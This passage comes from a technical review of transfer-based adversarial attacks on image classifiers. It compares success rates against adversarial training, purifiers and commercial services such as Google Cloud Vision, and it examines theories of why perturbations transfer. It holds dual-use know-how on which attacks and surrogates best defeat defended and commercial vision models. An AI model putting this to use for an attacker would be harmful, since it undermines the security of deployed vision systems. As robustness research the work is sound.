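PGD succeeded on at least 98% of images against each of three simpler defences, which reduced the colour depth, replaced random pixels or resized the image. It succeeded on only 79.6% against an undefended DenseNet-121, so the classifier behind these defences was probably the ResNet-50 surrogate itself. If so, the results don't measure transfer between networks. Zhao and colleagues also point out that an undefended ViT would have ranked about fourth among their nine defences.

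### The families on five defences

Wang and colleagues tested far more attacks, including the newer ones, on five defences. Their adversarially trained network differs from AT. The success rates below are percentages, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

| Family | Attack | Adversarial training | Randomised smoothing | HGD | NRP | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | I-FGSM | 39.7 | 26.2 | 5.9 | 42.3 | 8.7 |
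| Optimiser | MI | 40.6 | 27.4 | 17.9 | 58.5 | 13.3 |
| Optimiser | PGN | 49.0 | 42.3 | 75.2 | 78.0 | 44.5 |
| Optimiser | MEF | 47.6 | 41.2 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 44.3 |
| Input | TI | 41.7 | 32.5 | 25.4 | 56.6 | 32.3 |
| Input | L2T | 48.6 | 39.6 | 85.5 | 80.2 | 42.1 |
| Input | OPS | 60.9 | 69.4 | 98.1 | 92.5 | 88.9 |
| Surrogate | BPA | 43.9 | 33.2 | 76.3 | 76.9 | 29.4 |
| Surrogate | AWT | 50.5 | 44.9 | 77.4 | 80.5 | 49.2 |
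| Surrogate | DRA | 70.8 | 85.7 | 93.2 | 86.4 | 75.3 |
| Feature loss | BFA | 44.6 | 33.0 | 78.0 | 79.7 | 26.0 |
| Generator | LTP | 41.1 | 29.4 | 97.3 | 69.8 | 26.0 |

Wang and colleagues don't report error rates on unattacked images, so the first column is easy to misread. I-FGSM, which barely transfers, scores 39.7%, and the lowest score of any untargeted attack is 38.4%, so the network probably mislabels nearly 40% of the images without an attack. If its clean error is 39%, MI causes errors on about 3% of the images the network would otherwise label correctly, MEF on 14%, OPS on 36% and DRA on 52%. The published rates of 40.6%, 47.6%, 60.9% and 70.8% make these attacks look much more similar than they are.

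OPS is the strongest attack on the three purifiers, and DRA is the strongest on adversarial training and randomised smoothing. This may be partly because the purifiers usually protect an ordinary classifier, so an attack that works on many ordinary classifiers only has to survive the cleaning. Adversarial training changes the classifier itself, and smoothing normally uses a classifier trained on noisy images. DRA's retraining also gives its surrogate smaller gradients, which may make the surrogate more like these classifiers.

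Only OPS and DRA exceeded a 50.5% success rate on the adversarially trained network. HGD's vulnerability is much closer to that of an undefended CNN. LTP, for example, succeeded on 97.3% of images against HGD but added almost no errors on the adversarially trained network.

Some rankings from undefended networks also change on defended models. MEF's eleven-point lead over PGN disappears against adversarial training, smoothing and DiffPure. TI transfers worse than MI to undefended networks but does better against smoothing and much better against DiffPure. TI blurs the gradient, so its advantage supports the idea that smooth perturbations are harder for DiffPure to remove.

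The two evaluations give very different results for the other purifiers. Against HGD, the basic iterative attack succeeded on 84.5% of images in one and 5.9% in the other. Against NRP, CDA succeeded on 3.9% in Zhao and colleagues' test and 70.8% in the review. Differences in surrogate weights could hardly produce a gap of 67 points, so the purifier's implementation or the classifier behind it probably differed. These scores apply to a complete pipeline, so quoting them as properties of HGD or NRP in general would be unwise.

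### Surrogates with defences of their own

The strongly robust version of RFA was the best attack on all three adversarially trained networks, but it did worse than PGD on two undefended CNNs. It succeeded on 77.7% of images against DenseNet-121, compared with 79.6% for PGD, and on 68.7% against VGG-19, compared with 72.7%. It did much better than PGD on Inception-v3 (81.1% compared with 43.6%) and ViT (73.3% compared with 21.2%).

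A likely reason is that ordinary networks respond to faint patterns that adversarially trained networks have learned to ignore. An attack on an ordinary surrogate exploits these patterns, so it transfers to some ordinary CNNs but not to a robust target. An attack on a robust surrogate has to alter coarser features, which more kinds of network use, but this requires a larger perturbation. At 8/255, RFA's success fell to 22.7% on DenseNet-121 and 17.6% on ViT. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop to the surrogate's training, which made it resistant to perturbations of exactly that size.

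The lightly robust version avoids much of this trade-off on undefended networks, reaching 99.1% on DenseNet-121 and 63.1% on ViT at the full budget. But it raised AT's error by less than three points, so neither of the two is clearly better for an attacker who doesn't know whether the target is defended.

Fenaux and colleagues studied this choice on a larger scale, running nine attacks, including Admix, OPS, PGN and LGV, against 68 undefended and 17 defended ImageNet models with a budget of 4/255. The table shows the average increase in error rate, in percentage points. The defended surrogate has median robustness among those they collected.

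| Surrogate | Undefended targets | Defended targets |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 33.2 | 1.7 |
| Defended | 8.2 | 4.2 |

Attacks did better when the surrogate and target were both defended or both undefended. LGV was a partial exception, since from a defended surrogate it added 30.8 points on undefended targets but only 2.5 on defended ones. Fenaux and colleagues suggest that LGV's further training removes the surrogate's robustness.

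They conclude that earlier ImageNet tests understated the damage to defended models by 4.22 points. This figure comes from a game in which the attacker chooses an attack and a type of surrogate, while the defender chooses whether to deploy a defended model. (It matches the last entry in the table by coincidence.) With only undefended surrogates, the attacker's best option is OPS, and the target's error rate is 32.0%. With defended surrogates allowed, the attacker mostly runs variance tuning on one, and the error rate rises to 36.2%. Defended models mislabelled 28.3% of images without any attack, so allowing defended surrogates roughly doubles the added damage, from 3.7 to 7.9 points.

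That is a large correction in relative terms, but the defended models still kept most of their accuracy at this budget. The claim that earlier evaluations used only undefended surrogates is also too broad, because Zhao and colleagues had tested RFA on defended networks.

Fenaux and colleagues found no clear link between a surrogate's robustness and how well its attacks transfer to other defended models. They tested ten surrogates on CIFAR-10 and found correlations between −0.5 and 0.5, but a sample this small could easily miss a moderate relationship.

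### Weaknesses shared within a family of defences

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* examined whether defences of the same kind fail on the same images. It used 4/255 as its main budget because an untargeted attack at 16/255 may simply degrade the image until many models misclassify it. On three undefended networks, lowering the budget from 16/255 to 4/255 reduced the success rate of OPS from 71.9% to 14.3% and that of MEF from 49.4% to 8.6%, although both attacks still fooled the surrogate on at least 96% of images.

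A smaller budget weakens any attack, so this drop doesn't prove that distortion caused the earlier successes. In the same test, plain PGD at 16/255 misled the three networks on only 6.2% of images, so a change of that size is not enough by itself to mislead them. A better reason for testing at 4/255 is that developers commonly build and evaluate ImageNet defences for that budget, and a test at 16/255 alone cannot show whether such a defence works as designed.

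The researchers compared four adversarially trained classifiers by marking where each is sensitive. For every pixel value with gradient g, they recorded

m = sign(g) if |g| > 0.00001, and m = 0 otherwise

They then measured the cosine similarity between the resulting maps. It was close to zero when at least one of the two classifiers was ordinary, and positive when both were robust, even across architectures. Transfer followed the same pattern, but it was weak. Between different robust classifiers, PGD succeeded on 5.8% of images and OPS on 5.9%. From an ordinary ResNet-50 to a robust classifier, PGD succeeded on 0.4% and OPS on 2.2%. The shared weakness is measurable, but at this budget it hardly supports the claim in the paper's subtitle that one breach exposes the whole family.

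The results for purifiers are more serious. PGDTransfer runs PGD through a simplified diffusion purifier and the classifier behind it, averaging the gradients over five random passes. At 4/255, it succeeded on an average of 79.5% of images across eight purifiers based on filtering, compression or diffusion. (The published average of 80.4% includes a classifier without a purifier.) Against DiffPure, PGDTransfer succeeded on 63.6% of images, compared with 6.0% for ordinary PGD, which was barely above the clean error of 4.8%.

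However, the surrogate and every target used the same ResNet-50 behind the purifier, so only the purifier was unknown to the attacker. The shared classifier doesn't fully explain the success, because attacks through a simple blurring filter had a success rate below 8% against DiffPure. But an attacker who also had to guess the classifier would probably do much worse, because attacks transferred poorly between ordinary classifiers at this budget.

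These findings also qualify Fenaux and colleagues' suggestion that a secret mixture of defences could improve security. Switching between defences at random helps only if they fail on different images, but one adversarial image could often defeat several of the eight purifiers.

### Commercial services

Zhao and colleagues also tested Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service whose architecture and training data they did not know. For each attack, they submitted 100 randomly chosen adversarial images made on ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255. The service doesn't use ImageNet's labels, so they counted an image as a success when its top label differed from the original photograph's.

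PGD succeeded on 55% of images, MI on 61%, DI on 65%, the strongly robust version of RFA on 77%, IAA on 79% and GAPF on 94%. With 100 images, a rate of 55% has a standard error of about five points, so DI's lead over PGD could be due to chance, but GAPF's could not. The averages for each family of attacks, which are more reliable, were 61% for optimisers, 64% for input transformations, 69% for feature losses, 69% for changes to the surrogate and 83% for generators.

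The definition of success is looser than in the ImageNet tests, because a change from one correct label to another, such as from "dog" to "mammal", would count. This may be why PGD scored higher on the service than on Inception-v3, where it reached 43.6%. It may also explain why the activation attack (AA), which pushes the surrogate's features towards those of another picture, scored 67% on the service despite doing worse than PGD on DenseNet-121 and VGG-19. Some label changes may therefore reflect a general loss of image quality, especially as generators also make some of the most visible perturbations.

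Earlier tests of commercial services are hard to compare with these results. Papernot and colleagues trained their surrogates on the services' own answers, while Liu and colleagues tested Clarifai with much larger perturbations. Mao and colleagues tested several services in 2022, but used only attacks published before 2017, such as FGSM and DeepFool. Nearly all the methods compared here are newer than those attacks.

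A test of this kind also can't show why an attack worked, because outsiders don't know whether the service filters its inputs, combines several models or shares training data with the surrogate. A result from one service does not apply to another, and may not apply to the same service after an update. Submitting the same photographs with random noise of equal size would be an easy control to add, and would show how many of PGD's 55 label changes depend on the surrogate's gradients.

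## Theory and measurements of why perturbations transfer

Researchers have studied why perturbations transfer by using pairs of networks they can inspect. They have proved a few inequalities, mostly under strong assumptions, and measured many correlations.

### The analogy with generalisation

Many attacks borrow from techniques for training classifiers. Chen and colleagues make the reasoning explicit. Ideally, the attacker would solve

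maximise over x′: E_f[ J(f(x′), y) ], with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

where E_f is the average over all classifiers f that might be the target. Nobody can compute that average, so the attacker uses the available surrogates instead. Training involves the same substitution, since developers want a low loss on all images but can only minimise it on a training set. The perturbation therefore corresponds to a network's weights, the surrogates to training images and the target model to a test image.

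In this analogy, extra surrogates are extra training data and input transformations are data augmentation. Both usually improve transfer. Momentum fits the analogy less well. Chen and colleagues describe it as a way to avoid poor optima, but it is classically used to speed up optimisation, and an attack that fits the surrogate faster might overfit sooner.

By the same analogy, success on the target should eventually fall as an attack keeps fitting its surrogate. Success does fall for MI and NI in longer runs, and Zhao and colleagues call this overfitting. But most other iterative attacks keep improving, which fits better with Zheng and colleagues' explanation that accumulated momentum causes the decline.

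Other results fit the analogy badly. In ordinary machine learning, a model usually performs best when it is trained under the conditions it will be tested in. Zhao and colleagues trained a perturbation generator with budgets from 4 to 32 brightness steps, and found that a training budget of 8 to 16 gave the best transfer at every test budget. They have no explanation for this.

More surrogates can also make an attack worse. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, trained a CIFAR-10 surrogate with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly. When they replaced this network with an LGV collection, whose further training did not use SAM, success on Inception-v3 at 4/255 fell from 74.9% to 69.2%. The analogy fits this result only if the new surrogates count as bad data, and it provides no way to recognise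 bad data in advance.

The analogy also does not provide the guarantees of learning theory, which require many independent examples. Chen and colleagues accept that the usual number of surrogates is too small for a useful bound.

### Gradient alignment and surrogate complexity

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, started from the target model's loss instead. Let ĝ be the surrogate's gradient at the original image and g the target's. To first order, a perturbation δ changes the target's loss by the dot product δ·g. If δ may have an L2 norm of at most ε, the best single step on the surrogate is δ = ε·ĝ/‖ĝ‖₂. Substituting gives

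change in the target's loss ≈ ε·(ĝ·g)/‖ĝ‖₂ = ε·‖g‖₂·cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. An attacker who knew the target's gradient would achieve ε·‖g‖₂, so cos θ is the fraction of that effect that survives transfer. The size of g depends only on the target, and a target with larger gradients is easier to attack.

If an attacker can change each pixel value by at most ε and follows the signs of the surrogate's slopes, the target's loss changes by approximately ε·Σᵢ sign(ĝᵢ)·gᵢ, where gᵢ and ĝᵢ are the slopes of the target's and surrogate's losses with respect to pixel value i. Suppose the target's slopes for three pixel values are 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2, and the surrogate's are all positive. The target's loss then rises by about 0.4ε, compared with 1.0ε if the attacker knew the signs of the target's slopes.

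The formula is exact if the target's loss is linear and a good approximation if the step is small or the loss has little curvature. It doesn't describe where a ten-step attack ends up, because the gradients change from step to step.

Demontis and colleagues add a third quantity that does not come from this derivation. It is the variance of the surrogate's loss at a given point when the surrogate is retrained on new samples from the same distribution. If retraining moves the peaks of the loss, an attack that reaches one of them is probably exploiting a chance result of training. They expected complex (weakly regularised) models to have higher variance and so to be worse surrogates.

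Their main image experiment separated handwritten eights from nines. They trained linear and kernel support vector machines, logistic and ridge classifiers, small neural networks and random forests, each in a more complex and a less complex version. They trained the surrogate and the target on separate sets of 5,900 images and ran each experiment ten times. For every kind of surrogate they could attack using gradients, attacks made on the less complex version transferred significantly better. Attacks made on surrogates trained with a fifth of the data transferred almost as well.

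Gradient alignment correlated significantly with the ratio of transfer success to direct success. Experiments on Android malware gave similar results. But complexity can only be compared between models of the same kind, and the neural networks had only two hidden layers, so these experiments provide little evidence on whether a ResNet or a ViT is the better ImageNet surrogate.

The attacks also often misled random forests, which the formula does not cover because they have no gradient to align with. One tree tested whether a pixel value exceeded 0.002, and the attack happened to raise that value from 0 to 0.028.

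The formula need not conflict with the early finding by Liu and colleagues that gradients of different ImageNet networks are roughly at right angles. Two random directions in 268,203 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.002, so a cosine of 0.05 is some 25 times larger than chance even though the angle is close to 90 degrees. Zhang, Hu and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.141, an angle of about 82 degrees, between an ordinary ResNet-18 and a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. PGD at 8/255 nevertheless transferred between such networks on 71.4% of images.

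### Smoothness against similarity

*A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* had found that slight adversarial training improves a surrogate, while strong adversarial training can make it worse. If smoother, less complex surrogates were always better, more training should keep helping. Zhang, Hu and colleagues explain the reversal by a trade-off between two properties:

- **Smoothness** depends on the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of the surrogate's loss, averaged over unaltered images. A smaller value means a smoother surrogate, whose gradient changes less as the image moves.
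- **Similarity** is the average cosine between the surrogate's and the target's gradients.

The loss in adversarial training is the ordinary loss plus the increase in loss between the original image and the nearby image with the highest loss. If the gradient at the original image is zero, this increase is approximately ½·σ·ε², where σ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of the loss with respect to the input and ε is the perturbation budget used in training. A larger budget therefore penalises curvature more heavily.

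Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that curvature fell steeply at small training budgets and then levelled off, while similarity to other networks kept falling. A slightly robust model therefore gains most of the smoothness and loses little similarity, whereas larger budgets mainly reduce similarity. They attribute that reduction to training on images unlike natural ones.

The pattern also appeared on commercial services. The surrogates were ResNet-50s trained on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. With an attack budget of 8/255, surrogates adversarially trained with L2 budgets of 0, 1 and 5 gave success rates of 30.0%, 38.2% and 22.2% on Baidu's service, and 18.6%, 35.0% and 15.6% on Alibaba's. With an attack budget of 16/255, the surrogate trained with a budget of 5 was about level with the ordinary one (budget 0) on Baidu and ahead of it on Alibaba. A larger perturbation moves the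 image further from where the attack computed its first gradient, so the surrogate's smoothness should matter more.

#### What the bound proves

The corrected version of their theorem gives a lower bound on the probability of transfer:

P ≥ 1 − γ_f − γ_g − α − [ ε(1 + α) − (1 − α)(c_f − ε·√(2 − 2S)) ] / (ε − c_g)

Here γ_f and γ_g are the error rates of the surrogate and target on unaltered images, and α limits how often the attack fails on the surrogate. ε is now the attack's L2 budget, and S is the lowest cosine similarity between the two models' gradients over all images. The term c_f rises as the surrogate becomes smoother, and c_g depends on the target. The bound therefore improves with both smoothness and similarity.

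It guarantees very little at realistic values, though. Suppose that neither model makes errors on unaltered images, that the attack always misleads the surrogate, that c_f has its largest possible value, ε, and that c_g, which the paper argues is small, is zero. The bound then simplifies to

P ≥ 1 − √(2 − 2S)

which is positive only if S exceeds 0.5. With the measured average cosine of 0.141 it is −0.31, and the lowest cosine must be at least as bad. A probability is never negative, so the theorem is compatible with no transfer at all between these networks.

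Another weakness of the proof is that it bounds the curvature along the whole path from the original image to the attacked one, while the paper defines smoothness only at original images. That step needs an extra assumption about the region between the two images.

#### What the training experiments show

The evidence for the trade-off is therefore experimental. Zhang, Hu and colleagues trained surrogates with adversarial training, data augmentation or gradient penalties, using three random seeds for each kind. The table gives PGD's success rate (%) on VGG-16 with a budget of 8/255. The surrogate was a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNette.

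| Training of the surrogate | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.4 | 28.7 |
| Strong CutMix augmentation | 15.7 | 8.9 |
| Mild label smoothing | 44.8 | 13.2 |
| Adversarial training | 82.7 | 52.1 |
| Penalty on the gradient of the logits | 91.3 | 68.5 |
| SAM | 94.1 | 58.7 |
| SAM with the logit-gradient penalty | 96.6 | 76.6 |

Label smoothing, which trains on slightly uncertain labels, is the clearest evidence that smoothness alone is not enough for good transfer. It made the surrogates smoother on both datasets but lowered similarity and cut transfer sharply. SAM produced less smooth surrogates than the logit-gradient penalty but better similarity, and it transferred better on CIFAR-10 and worse on ImageNette. Smoothness and similarity together can explain both outcomes, but the two-factor account didn't predict which would matter more on which dataset.

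The CutMix result is consistent with the success of input transformations in attacks, because transforming the image during an attack varies the input to a fixed surrogate, while augmentation during training changes the surrogate itself. If the 2026 review by Wang and colleagues used the strongly augmented ResNet-50 weights it recommends, that augmentation could explain part of its low success rate for the basic iterative attack.

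Across all these surrogates, transfer success correlated with similarity at 0.59 to 0.92 and with smoothness at 0.41 to 0.77, depending on the dataset, target and budget. Together the two explained 69% to 92% of the variation in success, and adding surrogate accuracy and success on the surrogate raised this by at most about five percentage points. Many of the surrogates differ only in the strength of one training method, so they are not independent observations.

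An attacker can't measure a surrogate's similarity to a hidden target, and that similarity depends on the target. The adversarially trained surrogate was slightly less aligned than an ordinary surrogate with an ordinary VGG-16, but its cosine similarity with an adversarially trained VGG-16 was 0.047 higher. This fits the results on defended models, where strongly robust surrogates did best against robust targets.

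### Surrogates that classify badly

The bound gets worse as the surrogate makes more errors, and an accurate surrogate might share more with its target. Zhao and colleagues tested this on several modified versions of ResNet-50. The table shows each version's attack success rate on DenseNet-121 and its accuracy on unaltered images, both in per cent. It also shows the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outputs of surrogate and target, where lower means more similar. DSM is a surrogate trained on soft labels, which spread probability over several classes.

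| Surrogate | Success | Accuracy | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 79.6 | 100.0 | 14.8 |
| SGM | 90.3 | 100.0 | 14.8 |
| DSM | 95.7 | 97.6 | 15.9 |
| LinBP | 98.1 | 100.0 | 14.8 |
| RFA, lightly robust | 99.1 | 96.4 | 16.0 |
| IAA | 99.5 | 34.9 | 22.4 |

IAA mislabels about two thirds of the test images before any attack but still transfers best, except to Inception-v3 and ViT, where the lightly robust surrogate did better. The test images were all ones that the unmodified network had classified correctly, so that network's accuracy is 100% by design, and IAA's 34.9% is not its accuracy on ImageNet as a whole.

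Zhao and colleagues see a clear negative correlation between transfer and the surrogate's other properties, but six surrogates are weak evidence for a general rule. LinBP, however, raised success by more than 18 points without reducing the surrogate's accuracy, and DSM improved on the unmodified network in two measures of how well heat maps explain its predictions. It is safer to conclude that transfer doesn't require a surrogate that classifies well or produces outputs similar to the target's, because an attack uses the surrogate's gradients, which can remain useful when its labels are wrong.

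The theorem of Zhang, Hu and colleagues also does not apply to most of IAA's images. They count an attack as a transfer only if both networks label the original image correctly. The target misclassified 99.5% of IAA's images, but at most 34.9% could meet this condition.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues found a similar result on ImageNet when they used two versions of ViT-B/16 to attack six CNNs, with PGD and a budget of 16/255. The standard version was 84.5% accurate, and its attacks succeeded on an average of 38.9% of images. A version trained with SAM was less accurate, at 80.2%, but its attacks succeeded on 60.6% of images. SAM may not account for the whole difference, because the standard version had been pretrained on a larger dataset and fine-tuned with strong augmentation.

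### Whether flat maxima cause transfer

Flatness describes the loss around the finished adversarial image, whereas smoothness describes the surrogate around unaltered images. Attacks such as RAP, PGN and MEF optimise for flatness directly. The usual argument that flatness helps transfer assumes that the target's loss surface is a slightly shifted copy of the surrogate's. If the surrogate's loss has a maximum with curvature k, a shift of length u lowers the loss by about ½·k·u². With a shift of 0.5, the loss falls by 0.25 if k = 2 and by 2.5 if k = 20.

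There is no general theorem that real networks differ by such a shift. The bound behind CWA lets each network have its own optimum, but it assumes that sharpness and distance are uncorrelated. It also concerns the curvature of possible targets, while an attacker can flatten only the surrogates' loss. Ge and colleagues, who developed PGN, and Qiu and colleagues, who developed MEF, both acknowledge that the link between flatness and transfer lacks a theoretical basis.

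*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) presents a theorem in which flatness improves transfer when the discrepancy between surrogate and target is controlled. An attacker without access to the target can't check this condition. The paper's attack, DRAP, transferred better than versions of RAP and CWA that also sought flatness across several surrogates. The paper's explanation is that a single worst-case shift doesn't suit networks with different loss surfaces.

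Several measurements link flatness with transfer. In *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, Zhang and colleagues plotted the surrogate's loss around four randomly chosen images, a small sample, and found flatter peaks for their attack than for the baselines. *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) reports averages instead. For each attack it was added to, LI-Boost, the paper's add-on, reduced the variation of the loss around adversarial images and raised success on nine ordinary targets. But LI-Boost also made the perturbations more locally invariant, which is its main purpose, so either change could have caused the gain.

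The same paper warns against comparing its flatness measure between attacks. BSR, for example, reaches higher losses, which inflates the measured variation. More generally, doubling the loss function doubles every such variation but does not change the images a sign-based attack produces. Ranking different attacks by flatness therefore requires a measure that corrects for scale.

*Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment* (2023) left the attack unchanged and fine-tuned the surrogate to match another network's predictions. Transfer improved, and the loss around ordinary PGD images became flatter, even though PGD doesn't optimise for flatness. Fine-tuning also altered what the surrogate had learned, so the experiment can't show whether that change or the flatter loss improved transfer.

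The best evidence that flatness plays a causal role in transfer comes from changing the attack's objective directly. Ge and colleagues added a gradient-norm penalty to I-FGSM, and transfer rose. However, the penalty also changes the direction of each step, so this test does not isolate the effect of flatness.

Flatness alone can't be sufficient for transfer, because a region where the loss is uniformly low is also flat. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) makes this point and argues that an attack must also keep the loss high. The results in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* illustrate why both might matter. RAP beat PGN on MobileNet, 89.1% to 85.9%, but lost on ViT-B/16, 23.7% to 50.7%. An image's flatness on the surrogate doesn't depend on the target, so flatness alone can't explain the reversal. Perhaps RAP finds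 higher but sharper peaks, which would suit a target similar to the surrogate. Differences in gradient alignment could also produce this pattern.

Jiang and Chen's 2026 results with DI support a role for smoothing the gradient, though not specifically for flat maxima.

A more direct test would vary the strength of PGN's penalty while keeping the number of gradient evaluations fixed, then compare images with the same loss on the surrogate and the same gradient alignment with the target. If images in flatter regions of the surrogate's loss still transferred better, flatness would have an effect independent of loss and alignment.
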